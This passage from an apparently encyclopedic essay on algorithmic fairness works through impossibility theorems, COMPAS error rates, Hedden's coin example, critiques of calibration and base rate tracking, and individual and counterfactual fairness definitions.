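FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both, so the false positive rates must differ whenever the base rates do. The only exceptions are when PPV is 100% or the algorithm misses everyone who has the outcome.

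Suppose the employer in the worked example requires predictive parity, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups. In group A, p/(1 − p) is 1, so the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. In group B, p/(1 − p) is 0.25, so the rate is 5%. Counting people in group B gives the same rate. The employer selects 16 qualified people, so it can select only 4 of the 80 unqualified people without pushing the PPV below 0.8, and 4 out of 80 is 5%. An unqualified person in group A is therefore four times as likely to get the job as an unqualified person in group B. This difference disadvantages group B because selection is a benefit here, but it would disadvantage group A if selection meant going to jail.

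The employer could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% as well and keep predictive parity, but only by selecting 10 of that group's 50 qualified applicants. Group A's false negative rate would then rise to 80%.

The equation can also be used to estimate how much of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates comes from the base rates. Suppose COMPAS had given Black and white defendants the same PPV and the same FNR, each at the value for all 7,214 people (61% and 37%). With the base rates in ProPublica's data, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, compared with the actual 45% and 23%. If a higher-risk rating must be equally reliable and catch the same share of reoffenders in both groups, most of the gap follows from the difference in recorded reoffending. The calculation assumes that arrest records measure reoffending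 accurately, but heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may explain part of the recorded difference.

Chouldechova shows how the gap in false positive rates can lead to unequal punishment. Suppose a court gives one penalty to everyone rated low risk and a harsher one to everyone else. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, the difference between the average penalties for Black and white defendants is the difference between the two penalties times the difference in false positive rates. If the court jailed everyone with a higher-risk rating for 30 days and released the rest, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 13.5 days in jail, and their white counterparts would spend 7. The same gap has a different meaning where a high rating brings help instead of punishment, as with a federal score meant to guide supervision after conviction.

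### The same conflict for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They start from calibration within groups and add two conditions that resemble equal error rates. People who have the outcome must get the same average score in both groups, and so must people who lack it. They showed that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

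The proof is short. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate p, because a share s of the people with score s have the outcome. Let y be the average score of people who have the outcome and x the average score of people who lack it. Then

py + (1 − p)x = p, so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups but p is not, the equation has only one solution, y = 1 and x = 0. Everyone who has the outcome then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the equation is the same for both groups and the three conditions no longer conflict. For example, giving everybody the shared base rate as their score would satisfy all three, though it would be useless for telling people apart.

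The calibrated scores in the earlier hiring example show the conflict. Qualified people average 0.68 in group A and 0.41 in group B, while unqualified people average 0.32 in group A and 0.15 in group B. A qualified applicant from group B therefore gets a lower score, on average, than a qualified applicant from group A, even though each score correctly reflects the applicant's chance of being qualified.

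Developers cannot resolve this conflict with a better algorithm. The theorem covers any way of assigning probabilities, including a human judge's, and it holds even if the person assigning them knows the true frequency of the outcome for every combination of features. It does not cover the effect of finding more informative features, which could bring the predictions closer to perfect.

### Why any two kinds of measure conflict

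*Classification* sorts group fairness measures for scores into three families. Independence means that scores have the same distribution in every group, which for a yes-or-no decision amounts to equal selection rates. Separation means that, among people with the same outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group, which for a yes-or-no decision amounts to equal error rates. Sufficiency means that, among people with the same score or decision, the outcome is equally common in every group. When base rates differ between groups, a useful but imperfect prediction can satisfy at most one of the three.

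Independence and sufficiency can't both hold when two groups have different base rates. Independence means that both groups have the same mix of scores, and sufficiency means that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups. A group's base rate is the average of the outcome rates at each score, weighted by how many of its members have that score, so if both conditions held, the base rates would be equal.

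For independence and separation, write a group's selection rate in terms of its true positive rate (TPR, the share of people with the outcome whom the algorithm flags) and its false positive rate:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

If the groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). In the hiring example this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the gap between 50% and 32%. The gap closes only if TPR equals FPR, and then the algorithm selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, give an invented mortgage example in which a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers repay on time. The bank can have equal selection rates and equal error rates if it selects 30% of those who will repay and 30% of those who won't in each group,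 but this is no more accurate than a lottery. They recommend checking the base rates before enforcing equal selection rates. The proof assumes an outcome with only two values, and *Classification* notes that the result can fail when there are more.

Real credit data show the same conflict. *Classification* uses Federal Reserve statistics from 2003 on about 174,000 people to compare ways of setting thresholds. When thresholds gave every racial group the same acceptance rate, the false positive rate was more than three times as high for Black applicants as for Asian applicants. A false positive here is a loan to someone who later falls seriously behind on a debt.

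Separation and sufficiency conflict because, when error rates are equal across groups, a positive classification is more likely to be right in the group where the outcome is more common. This is also the reason behind the COMPAS dispute.

Test designers faced these problems around 1970, when they were arguing about whether school and employment tests were fair to Black candidates. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is fair if adding a candidate's race to the test score does not improve a linear prediction of how well the candidate will do. Flores and his co-authors defended COMPAS with much the same idea. Einhorn and Bass considered equal positive predictive values in 1971. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) cites work by Darlington, Thorndike, Cole, and Petersen and Novick from 1971 to 1976 as showing that the rival definitions could not all hold at once, and describes the debate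 as still unresolved.

### Can a longer checklist prove fairness?

Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of measures can certify an algorithm as fair in their sense of the word, even if the measures are compatible and the algorithm passes them all.

Suppose everyone in group A scores 50 on a test, while half of group B scores 0 and half scores 100. Both groups average 50, so they pass a check for equal averages. But a pass mark of 60 would admit nobody from group A and half of group B. An auditor could also check for equal pass rates at 60, but two groups could pass both checks and still have different pass rates at another mark.

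The proof makes this general. Each criterion takes some function c of a person's features X, such as whether the algorithm selects someone with those features, and asks that its average be equal in the two groups:

E[c(X) | G = a] = E[c(X) | G = b].

Smola and Smola represent each group's distribution of features as a vector in an infinite-dimensional space, chosen so that different distributions have different vectors. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' vectors. Each criterion corresponds to a direction v in the same space, and the groups satisfy it when v is at right angles to δ. Suppose the groups satisfy every criterion on a finite list but still differ. Then δ is at right angles to every direction on the list, but because it is not zero, it is not at right angles to itself. The direction of δ is therefore another criterion, which the groups violate. If this criterion is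 added to the list, some other pair of groups would satisfy the longer list and still differ. Unlike the theorem about scores, this one applies even when base rates are equal.

The result depends on counting any difference between the groups' data as unfairness. The extra criterion need not correspond to anything people would object to. For example, two groups of applicants might differ only in how far they live from the office, and the theorem would still guarantee a violation. Someone who thinks fairness means equal error rates at the threshold in use can check for it with two comparisons. Smola and Smola acknowledge that a finite list can certify a limited class of criteria, and that their framework does not cover individual and causal ideas of fairness.

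Their experiments also suggest that a few criteria can account for most of the difference between groups in practice. In the COMPAS data, the remaining difference between Black and white defendants was too small to measure once the groups satisfied the two most informative criteria. However, these criteria were directions that they computed from the data, not the familiar measures that auditors use. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate of fairness based on a standard set of tests, but it doesn't show whether any undetected difference matters.

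### Ways out

One response is to settle for nearly equal rates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this does not remove the conflict, since a score that nearly meets all three of their conditions must nearly predict perfectly or have groups with nearly equal base rates. How much this matters depends on the numbers. Smola and Smola give a simple bound for yes-or-no decisions:

gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

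The bound holds with either group's TPR and FPR on the right-hand side. The hiring example meets it exactly, with 18 points on each side. For COMPAS, using ProPublica's original data, the right-hand side is about 3.5 points, because the base rates differ by 12 points and the tool is not very accurate. The left-hand side is about 45 points, so the conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates did not force gaps nearly that large.

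Smaller gaps in error rates would have moved COMPAS further from predictive parity. If it had made mistakes at the same overall rates in both groups, the positive predictive values would have been about 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants, instead of 63% and 59%. People would disagree about whether to accept that tradeoff. *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, by Benger and Ligett, studies such tradeoffs between relaxed versions of sufficiency and separation.

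Greater accuracy eases the conflict between calibration and equal average scores, because both averages move towards their ideal values of 0 and 1. But it worsens the conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates, because an algorithm that tracks qualifications closely will reproduce any difference between groups in how common those qualifications are.

A developer can also apply one measure to the scores and another to the decisions. *Classification* notes that its impossibility proof does not rule out combining calibrated scores with equal error rates at the threshold, and the hiring example has both. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) credit Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar with working out in 2021 exactly when such scores exist.

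This resolves the conflict for someone who wants calibrated scores and equal error rates. It doesn't help an employer who wants "selected" to mean the same thing in both groups, because predictive parity still fails. It can also be awkward to carry out. The hiring example needs only one threshold, but equal error rates usually require a different threshold for each group, and sometimes a random draw among borderline cases. Many people object to openly treating applicants differently by group.

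The theorems also take base rates as fixed, although people may change their behaviour in response to how an institution classifies them. Penn and Patty model people who decide whether to comply with a rule, knowing that an algorithm will judge them. The institution first adjusts its classifier until the error rates are equal for two groups, adding randomness where necessary. Then it changes the stakes, such as the size of a fine or a benefit, until both groups comply at the same rate. With equal base rates and equal error rates, the groups have identical confusion matrices, so predictive parity holds as well.

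The drawback is that the same classification can have different consequences in different groups, such as a $200 fine in one and a $100 fine in the other. Penn and Patty point out that governments already scale some fines and benefits by income, but setting them by race or sex would be far harder to defend. Their result is a mathematical proof about a model, and it applies only where people can choose the outcome and care about the stakes. Tax compliance may meet those conditions, but having a disease or a job qualification that takes years to earn does not. If people respond only by gaming the features the algorithm uses, the base rates do not change and the original conflict remains.

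In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ben Green and Lily Hu write that calling an incompatibility between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". They are right that the theorems show only that certain equations cannot all hold, and that concluding fairness is impossible requires a further moral premise. Chouldechova likewise calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

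But their reply does not remove the choice for a court that uses COMPAS. If the court keeps predictive parity while the base rates differ, Black and white defendants must have different false positive rates or different false negative rates, unless every high rating turns out to be right. This is a dilemma only for someone who believes that fairness requires both predictive parity and equal error rates. That person has to give up one of the requirements or accept that the court cannot be fair.

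## Whether any group measure is what fairness requires

The court's dilemma would disappear if fairness did not require one of the two measures. Philosophers have therefore asked how a gap between groups, such as a difference in false positive rates, relates to unfairness. The gap might be unfair in itself, or it might only be evidence of unfairness that gives an auditor reason to look further. It might also have nothing to do with fairness.

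### Treating like cases alike

Many writers start from the maxim that like cases should be treated alike. Van Nood and Yeomans (2021), in *Fairness as Equal Concession*, describe the common measures as different ways of making this maxim measurable. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the maxim supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute. Suppose a Black defendant and a white defendant would both not reoffend if released. They are alike in what they will do, so they should have the same chance of a low rating, which is the idea behind equal error rates. Now suppose two other defendants both have a high rating. The court will treat them alike, which seems right only if they are equally likely to reoffend. This is the idea behind predictive parity.

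The maxim does not specify which similarities matter. Van Nood and Yeomans cite Aristotle, who thought honours should go to people in proportion to their merit, but compensation for an injury should restore both parties to their earlier position regardless of merit. Applying the maxim requires already knowing which features are relevant, and anyone who knows that doesn't need the maxim. Van Nood and Yeomans conclude that it amounts to little more than a demand to justify unequal treatment.

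### Hedden's coins

Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tries to settle the matter with a counterexample. His argument has three premises:

1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a measure, fairness does not require that measure.
2. A certain algorithm for predicting coin tosses is perfectly fair.
3. That algorithm can violate all of the usual group measures except calibration within groups.

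It follows that fairness requires none of the other measures. Calibration is the only candidate left, but the argument does not prove that fairness requires it. Hedden uses "unfairness" to mean unfairness to individuals because of a group they belong to. An interviewer who marks a candidate down for poor eye contact may be unfair, but not in this sense.

In the example, people are assigned at random both a weighted coin and a room, A or B. Each coin has a label giving its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method can be expected to predict as well.

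Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. Assume the tosses match the labels exactly, so 9 of the 12 people with 0.75 coins toss heads, and so on.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Average score of people who toss heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
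| Average score of people who toss tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| False negative rate | 1/10 = 10% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Share of "tails" predictions that are right | 7/8 = 88% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 4/20 = 20% | 8/20 = 40% |
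| Selection rate | 12/20 = 60% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The rooms differ on all ten measures listed below the base rate because Room B's coins are harder to predict. The impossibility theorems cannot explain these differences, since the base rates are equal.

Giving room A the same error rates as room B would require deliberately making worse predictions for room A. The algorithm would have to predict heads for only 63% of the people with 0.75 coins and for 30% of those with 0.125 coins, which would not help anyone in room B.

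### One threshold, different error rates

The same thing can happen wherever two groups differ in how risk is spread among their members. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this the problem of infra-marginality and notes that it has long complicated tests for discrimination in human decisions.

Suppose a court detains every defendant whose risk of reoffending is at least 40%. Group C has 60 defendants with a 10% risk and 40 with a 50% risk. Group D has 90 with a 10% risk and 10 with a 50% risk. Assume again that the risk estimates are right and that defendants would reoffend at exactly those rates.

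| Measure | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 40 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 20/74 = 27% | 5/86 = 6% |
| False negative rate | 6/26 = 23% | 9/14 = 64% |
| Positive predictive value | 20/40 = 50% | 5/10 = 50% |

A harmless defendant from group C is more than four times as likely to go to jail as a harmless defendant from group D. Yet the court applied the same risk threshold to everybody, so any two defendants with the same risk got the same decision. To find out whether a court has a double standard, one would look at the people just above and just below the threshold. Error rates also count people far from the threshold, so they reflect how many such people each group contains.

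The court could equalize the false positive rates by releasing about 31 of group C's 40 higher-risk defendants while still detaining all ten of group D's. Or it could detain about 20 of group D's low-risk defendants. The equal rates would then hide the harsher rule applied to group D. Goel warned in a talk abstract, quoted in the blog post *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. In the example, half of the 31 people released from group C would reoffend, and many of their victims might also belong to group C.

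### Rooms and social groups

Critics reply that people differ from the coins in Hedden's example. Hedden agrees that rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence how a coin lands, whereas race can affect people's behaviour and the features an algorithm uses. He answers that a single counterexample shows that fairness does not always require a given measure. He is right, but someone could still hold that fairness requires equal error rates between races in the United States and not between rooms.

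He offers a second example to close this gap. Any calibrated algorithm predicts some real behaviour, such as loan default, and the borrowers are sorted into two rooms at random. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room. But random sorting rarely produces large differences among thousands of people. The difference in COMPAS's false positive rates is too large to be an accident of sorting, and some of the other possible explanations involve injustice.

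*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarizes a paper by Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi, which replies to Hedden that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. One difference is that a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, while a defendant's score comes from the records of other people who resemble him. The quality of the score depends on which records exist and which features someone chose to collect.

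Suppose we change the coin example so that every coin in room B is certain to land one way. A careless labeller divided the coins into two piles and marked every coin with its pile's overall share of heads. The pile marked 0.6 has six coins that always land heads and four that always land tails, and the pile marked 0.4 has the reverse. Every number in the table stays the same, and the scores are still calibrated. But now the people in room B have a complaint, because careful labels would have given each of them a correct prediction. The gap in error rates was harmless in Hedden's version, so it is not unfair in itself, but it can be a sign of something unfair.

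Real applicants can be in a similar position. The Encyclopedia describes David Grant's idea of "evidentiary unfairness", in which a poor person who would repay a loan may be unable to show it because they share an address and other features with people who would not repay.

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone build this concern into their account of fairness. According to the Encyclopedia, they consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its developers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. How much the difference matters depends on whether it results from past injustice. Their account gives plausible results in Hedden's coin example. Nobody could improve the predictions for the people in room B, so they have no complaint, but they would have one if they were disadvantaged and their coins had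 been labeled carelessly.

The best objection is that a less accurate prediction can be better for the person it concerns. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. If its mistakes give men higher marks than they deserve, the exam hardly seems unfair to men compared with women. Similarly, at the university where racism lowers minority students' grades, a more accurate model could lead the university to reject more minority applicants. Lazar and Stone therefore have to account for the direction of the mistakes and how the decision-maker uses the predictions.

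Another defence of equal error rates also appeals to history. Kong reads Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan as treating high error rates as a rough measure of the burden that past discrimination places on a group, and equal error rates as a way to share that burden. This explains why unequal error rates matter between racial groups but not between people in different rooms. But it does not explain why a court should share the burden by changing which mistakes it makes, especially if it can do so only by detaining more low-risk people from another group. Kong's own objection is that sharing burdens equally does not address other harms, such as the spread of demeaning stereotypes.

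### Predictions and decisions

Someone might also say that the coin algorithm is neither fair nor unfair, because predicting a toss does nothing to anybody. Hellman argues that predictive parity concerns what to believe, while fairness usually concerns what to do. In one of her examples, a bat gets into a house and a doctor recommends rabies shots for the baby, even though infection is very unlikely, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. The juror should find John liable in a civil suit but acquit him in a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake.

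Hedden has three replies. If only decisions can be unfair, he argues, then his algorithm is not unfair, and his conclusion about predictions stands. He adds that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it, as when a guest at a club assumes from base rates that a Black man there is on the staff. Finally, he points out that even if we attached payoffs to the coin predictions, nobody would be treated differently because of their room.

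The last reply works for the coins because nothing suggests that a payoff matters more to people in one room than in the other, but a court's mistake may matter more to people in one group than in another. Long (2020), in *Against false positive rate equality as a measure of fairness*, agrees with Hedden that equal false positive rates do not track "anything about fairness". People whom a court wrongly classes as dangerous can complain about the mistake, but the false positive rate does not show that they ran a higher risk of it because of their group. According to the Encyclopedia, Long thinks fairness means giving equal weight to the risks and harms of error in each group, so if a mistake harms one group more, the threshold should be different for that group.

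Suppose a wrongful detention is as bad as a missed offence for one group, but twice as bad for another, whose members more often lose their jobs after a few days in jail. The threshold formula then gives a threshold of 50% for the first group and 67% for the second. But detention does not do the same harm to everyone in a group. A defendant in the second group with a secure job would benefit from the higher threshold, while a defendant in the first group who was about to lose his job would not. A court could avoid this by asking each defendant about his job, and then it would not need group thresholds.

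### Error ratios as evidence

Hellman proposes comparing groups by the ratio of their false positive rate to their false negative rate. She starts from the jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If juries followed this principle for white defendants but convicted Black defendants whenever guilt seemed more likely than not, the discrimination would be obvious. A difference in error ratios can look like the same double standard. COMPAS's false positive rate was 1.6 times its false negative rate for Black defendants, but half its false negative rate for white defendants.

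Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness rather than as unfair in itself, because the ratio also depends on whom a court is judging. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met in the street, a court that kept to Blackstone's standard would release almost all of them, and the ratio of its mistakes would be very different. Comparing ratios can therefore be very misleading. In the example of groups C and D, the court used the same threshold for both, yet the ratio is about 1.2 for group C and 0.09 for group D.

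Hellman has two other reasons for taking the ratio seriously. It can prompt people to check whether the data are wrong, for instance because police arrest one group more readily. It can also draw attention to what she calls compounding injustice. Suppose people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that keeps them in prison because of this may be predicting correctly, but it makes them suffer again for what someone else did to them. Both concerns arise from the difference in base rates, so an auditor who already knows the base rates learns little more from the ratio. Hellman replies that the ratio shows how the difference affects people, and so strengthens the case for spending money on better data.

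The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that an assessment of a crime-prediction tool should include its effects on everyone in a minority group, including people it protects from crime. Hellman accepts that benefits to others matter morally, but denies that they cancel unfairness between the people who were scored. She compares the tool to an exam that wrongly gives many well-prepared men low grades. Unprepared men who did not take the exam would face less competition for jobs, but this would not make the exam fair to the men who took it.

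According to the Encyclopedia's summary, Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King hold that fairness requires decision-makers to care equally about each group, and they treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness. Their view explains why people find a double standard offensive even before they know its effects. But the ratio is a poor guide to how much a decision-maker cares. The court that applied one threshold to groups C and D may have cared equally about both, though the ratios differed, and a court that cared less about group D could make the ratios equal by detaining about 37 of that group's low-risk defendants.

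Fabian Beigang's matched comparison is a better way to look for a double standard. It pairs people who are alike in everything relevant except group membership, then checks error rates and predictive values among the pairs. If an auditor matches 60 low-risk and 10 higher-risk defendants from group C with the same numbers from group D, the false positive rate is 5/59, or 8%, in both groups, and the false negative rate is 6/11, or 55%, in both. The gap disappears because the court applied the same standard to both groups. If the court had also detained low-risk people from group D, the auditor would have seen it in the comparison.

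The objection to this method is that the result depends on which features the auditor matches. If Black applicants earn less because of discrimination, comparing only people with equal incomes leaves out the effects of that discrimination. Matching people by the labels on their coins would likewise miss the careless labelling in room B. Some philosophers go further and argue that race partly consists of traits such as income, so there may be no people who differ only in race.

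### Whether calibration survives

Hedden gives the familiar argument for calibration, that a score should mean the same thing in every group. He writes that violating calibration "seems to amount to" treating people differently because of their group. He adds that fairness may require only sufficiency, the weaker form of calibration.

Calibration is not enough for fairness. In the hiring example, the employer could give everyone in group B a score of 0.2, the group's base rate. Those scores would be calibrated, but a threshold of 0.5 would exclude the whole group, including its 20 qualified applicants. Hedden also thinks calibration is probably insufficient, since fairness may restrict what goes into a score. But a rule against using group membership can conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins have no labels, but all those in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and all those in room B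 a 0.3 chance. Then only a score based on the person's room is calibrated. If he had to choose, Hedden would give up the rule against using group membership.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration cannot even ensure that a score means the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. Hu imagines eight groups of equal size in which everyone has a risk score of 8 out of 10. The table gives the share of each group that has the outcome.

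| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since the average risk in each of those groups is 80%. It is not calibrated by sex, because the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a white woman aged 20. Her score means an 80% risk if we classify her by race or age, 67.5% by sex, and 70% by all three together. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Hu argues that Hedden's case for calibration depends on a solution that Hedden does not defend.

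Hu also points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every possible group. For any other predictor, one could form a group from the people it got wrong. This is not very troubling, because nobody could identify such a group in advance. Emily's case is more serious because her age and sex are easy to find out.

Developers can try to calibrate scores for many overlapping groups at once, which is called multicalibration. Hu accepts that this can make predictions more accurate, but replies that scores will mean the same thing for everyone only if these groups include the right one for each person. If we could find each person's right group, we could look up the person's risk directly and would not need calibration to keep us from misreading the score.

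A defender of calibration could make the more modest claim that it protects people from unfairness based on one trait, such as race. Hu considers this little comfort to people treated unfairly in some other way. Hu also doubts that a statistic can show that a person got a score because they belong to a particular group, since most algorithms combine many features. But if a court knew the figures for men and women and still jailed everyone with a score of 8, it would be jailing women at a lower average risk than men. Calibration cannot guarantee fair treatment to each individual, as Hu argues, but checking it can still reveal a problem like this one. Hu leaves open whether some other argument could justify calibration.

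Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring we do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

Benjamin Eva agrees that fairness does not require calibration, and proposes a criterion he calls base rate tracking. It requires that any difference between two groups' average scores match the difference between their base rates:

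E[R | G = a] − E[R | G = b] = P(Y = 1 | G = a) − P(Y = 1 | G = b).

The coin algorithm satisfies this condition, since both rooms have an average score of 0.5 and a base rate of 50%. Hedden's example therefore doesn't count against it. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that the condition is weaker than calibration but still conflicts with equal error rates. The reason is similar to the one for selection rates. If the average score is y for people who have the outcome and x for people who lack it, in both groups, then the groups' average scores differ by (y − x) times the gap in base rates. This equals the gap itself only if prediction is perfect. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose another weakening of calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equal error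 rates.

The criterion also gives a different verdict on COMPAS from predictive parity. *Reevaluating COMPAS* finds that the tool deviates significantly from base rate tracking.

Eva supports his view with an insurance example in which there are four equally large groups and the score depends only on a driver's credit rating.

| Drivers | Actual risk | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
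| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

The scores are not calibrated within age groups. Old drivers are safer than young ones among those who score 5%, but more dangerous among those who score 10%. But both age groups have an average risk of 3.75% and an average score of 7.5%, so Eva concludes that the algorithm is fair to both. Hu disagrees. Credit does not predict how safely young people drive, yet a young driver with bad credit gets twice the score of one with good credit. An old driver with good credit also has too high a score compared with a young driver's, and is unlikely to be consoled by the fact that other old drivers' scores are too low. This is the best objection to base rate tracking, since a group's average can be right while the scores are unfair to many of its members.

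Eva's intuition that differences in risk should lead to differences in treatment also has exceptions. The Encyclopedia gives the example of airport security, which scans everyone's bags even though some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden. Many people think this is fair because it ignores those differences.

### When a false positive brings help

Suppose the court refers defendants with a risk of at least 40% to a voluntary job-training programme instead of detaining them. Twenty people in group C who would not have reoffended now get training, compared with five in group D. The false positive rates are still 27% for group C and 6% for group D, but people in group C who would not have reoffended no longer have a grievance.

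The false negatives now lose out, because they would have reoffended and got no help. They make up 64% of future reoffenders in group D and 23% in group C. Switching from detention to training therefore moves the complaint from group C, which has the higher false positive rate, to group D, which has the higher false negative rate, even though the scores, the threshold and the error rates stay the same.

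The hospital programme that chose patients by predicted cost had the same structure, because the patients with the most reason to complain were sick people it passed over. Hedden uses this point against all the measures he rejects. Whether a gap harms a group depends on how each kind of mistake affects people, which the confusion matrix does not record.

The legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that a higher false positive rate for Black defendants would matter less if courts responded to high risk scores with support and opportunities instead of jail. Hellman agrees but expects this change to be hard to carry out. Lenders and employers would need their own remedies.

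Hedden also favours looking for remedies outside the algorithm. He compares the problem to a city's plan to charge drivers for entering the centre at rush hour, which could hurt poorer people. The city can keep the charge and cut poorer people's income tax. If no such remedy is politically possible, he accepts that there may be good reason to change a fair algorithm or stop using it.

A family may want support from a child-welfare agency but fear that a visit will end with the agency taking their child. For that family, a false positive may be a serious harm even if officials call the visit help.

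## Fairness to the individual

Group measures do not show why a mistake fell on one person rather than another. Suppose two groups of 100 people apply for a job, and 50 in each group are qualified. An algorithm selects 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from each group. The confusion matrices are identical, so any measure calculated from them is the same for both groups. But suppose the ten qualified people it rejected in each group had all used two-column CVs, which the software could not read. Each of them can complain that the employer rejected them for a reason unrelated to the job, and that complaint does not depend on their group.

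*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a deliberate case. An advertiser shows an offer to the same share of two groups, but picks people likely to want it in one group and people very unlikely to want it in the other. This effectively shuts out the second group, even though selection rates are equal.

### Similar people, similar treatment

To rule out such cases, Dwork and colleagues require an algorithm to treat similar people similarly. Let d(x, y) be the distance between two people, from 0 if they are alike in everything that matters to the decision to 1 if they are completely different. The algorithm M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. The condition is

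D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between two people's chances of selection. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of getting the job, the other must have a chance between 60% and 80%. Giving everyone the same chance always satisfies the condition, so Dwork and colleagues let the employer choose whichever permitted method best serves its aims.

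An ordinary threshold usually violates the condition, because a person just above it is certain to be selected and a person just below it has no chance, however alike they are. A lottery can satisfy the condition, but it selects fewer qualified people on average. In group A of the worked example, 50 people score 0.8 and 50 score 0.2. If the distance between two people is the difference between their scores, high and low scorers' chances of selection may differ by at most 60 percentage points. An employer who wants to select 50 people then does best by giving high scorers an 80% chance and low scorers a 20% chance. On average, 34 of the 50 people selected will be qualified, compared with 40 under the threshold.

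The condition doesn't guarantee equal selection rates either. Dwork and colleagues prove that the gap between two groups can be as large as the average distance that members of one group would have to move for the group to match the other. For groups A and B, using the same distance as before, that is 30 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could exploit such a gap by driving away everyone with a poor credit score, including most members of a minority group.

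To define the distance, someone must first decide which similarities between people matter, and that is a moral judgement, as it is with the maxim about like cases. Two university applicants might have the same test score, although one went to a well-funded school and the other to a school with no advanced classes. If distance depends only on test scores, the university must treat them alike. If it depends on talent, the second applicant may be closer to someone with a higher score. Dwork and colleagues discuss adjusting the distance in this way as a form of affirmative action. A supporter and an opponent of affirmative action could therefore both satisfy the condition while admitting different students. Jacobs and Wallach call similarity between people an essentially contested construct, and complain that papers on individual fairness often play this down.

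Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the distance is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization could set it publicly, so that people could criticize and improve it. They also note that lenders and colleges already compare people by credit scores or test results. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes learning the distance by asking a fair-minded human arbiter a limited number of questions about who resembles whom. This could make a distance easier to build, but a different arbiter might produce a different one.

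The condition is most useful where people already agree about which differences matter. Nobody thinks that the layout of a CV makes two accountants dissimilar, so an employer who checked the software against the condition would have found the fault.

### The same person in another group

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with the same person in a different group instead of with other people. A prediction is counterfactually fair if, for a person with features x in group a, and for any other group b,

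P(Ŷ_{G←a}(U) = y | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ_{G←b}(U) = y | X = x, G = a)

for every possible prediction y. U stands for background factors that a person's group does not affect, and Ŷ_{G←b}(U) is the prediction the person would get with the same background factors but in group b. Checking this requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing what affects what. An analyst estimates U from what is known about the person, changes the group in the equations, and recalculates everything that depends on it.

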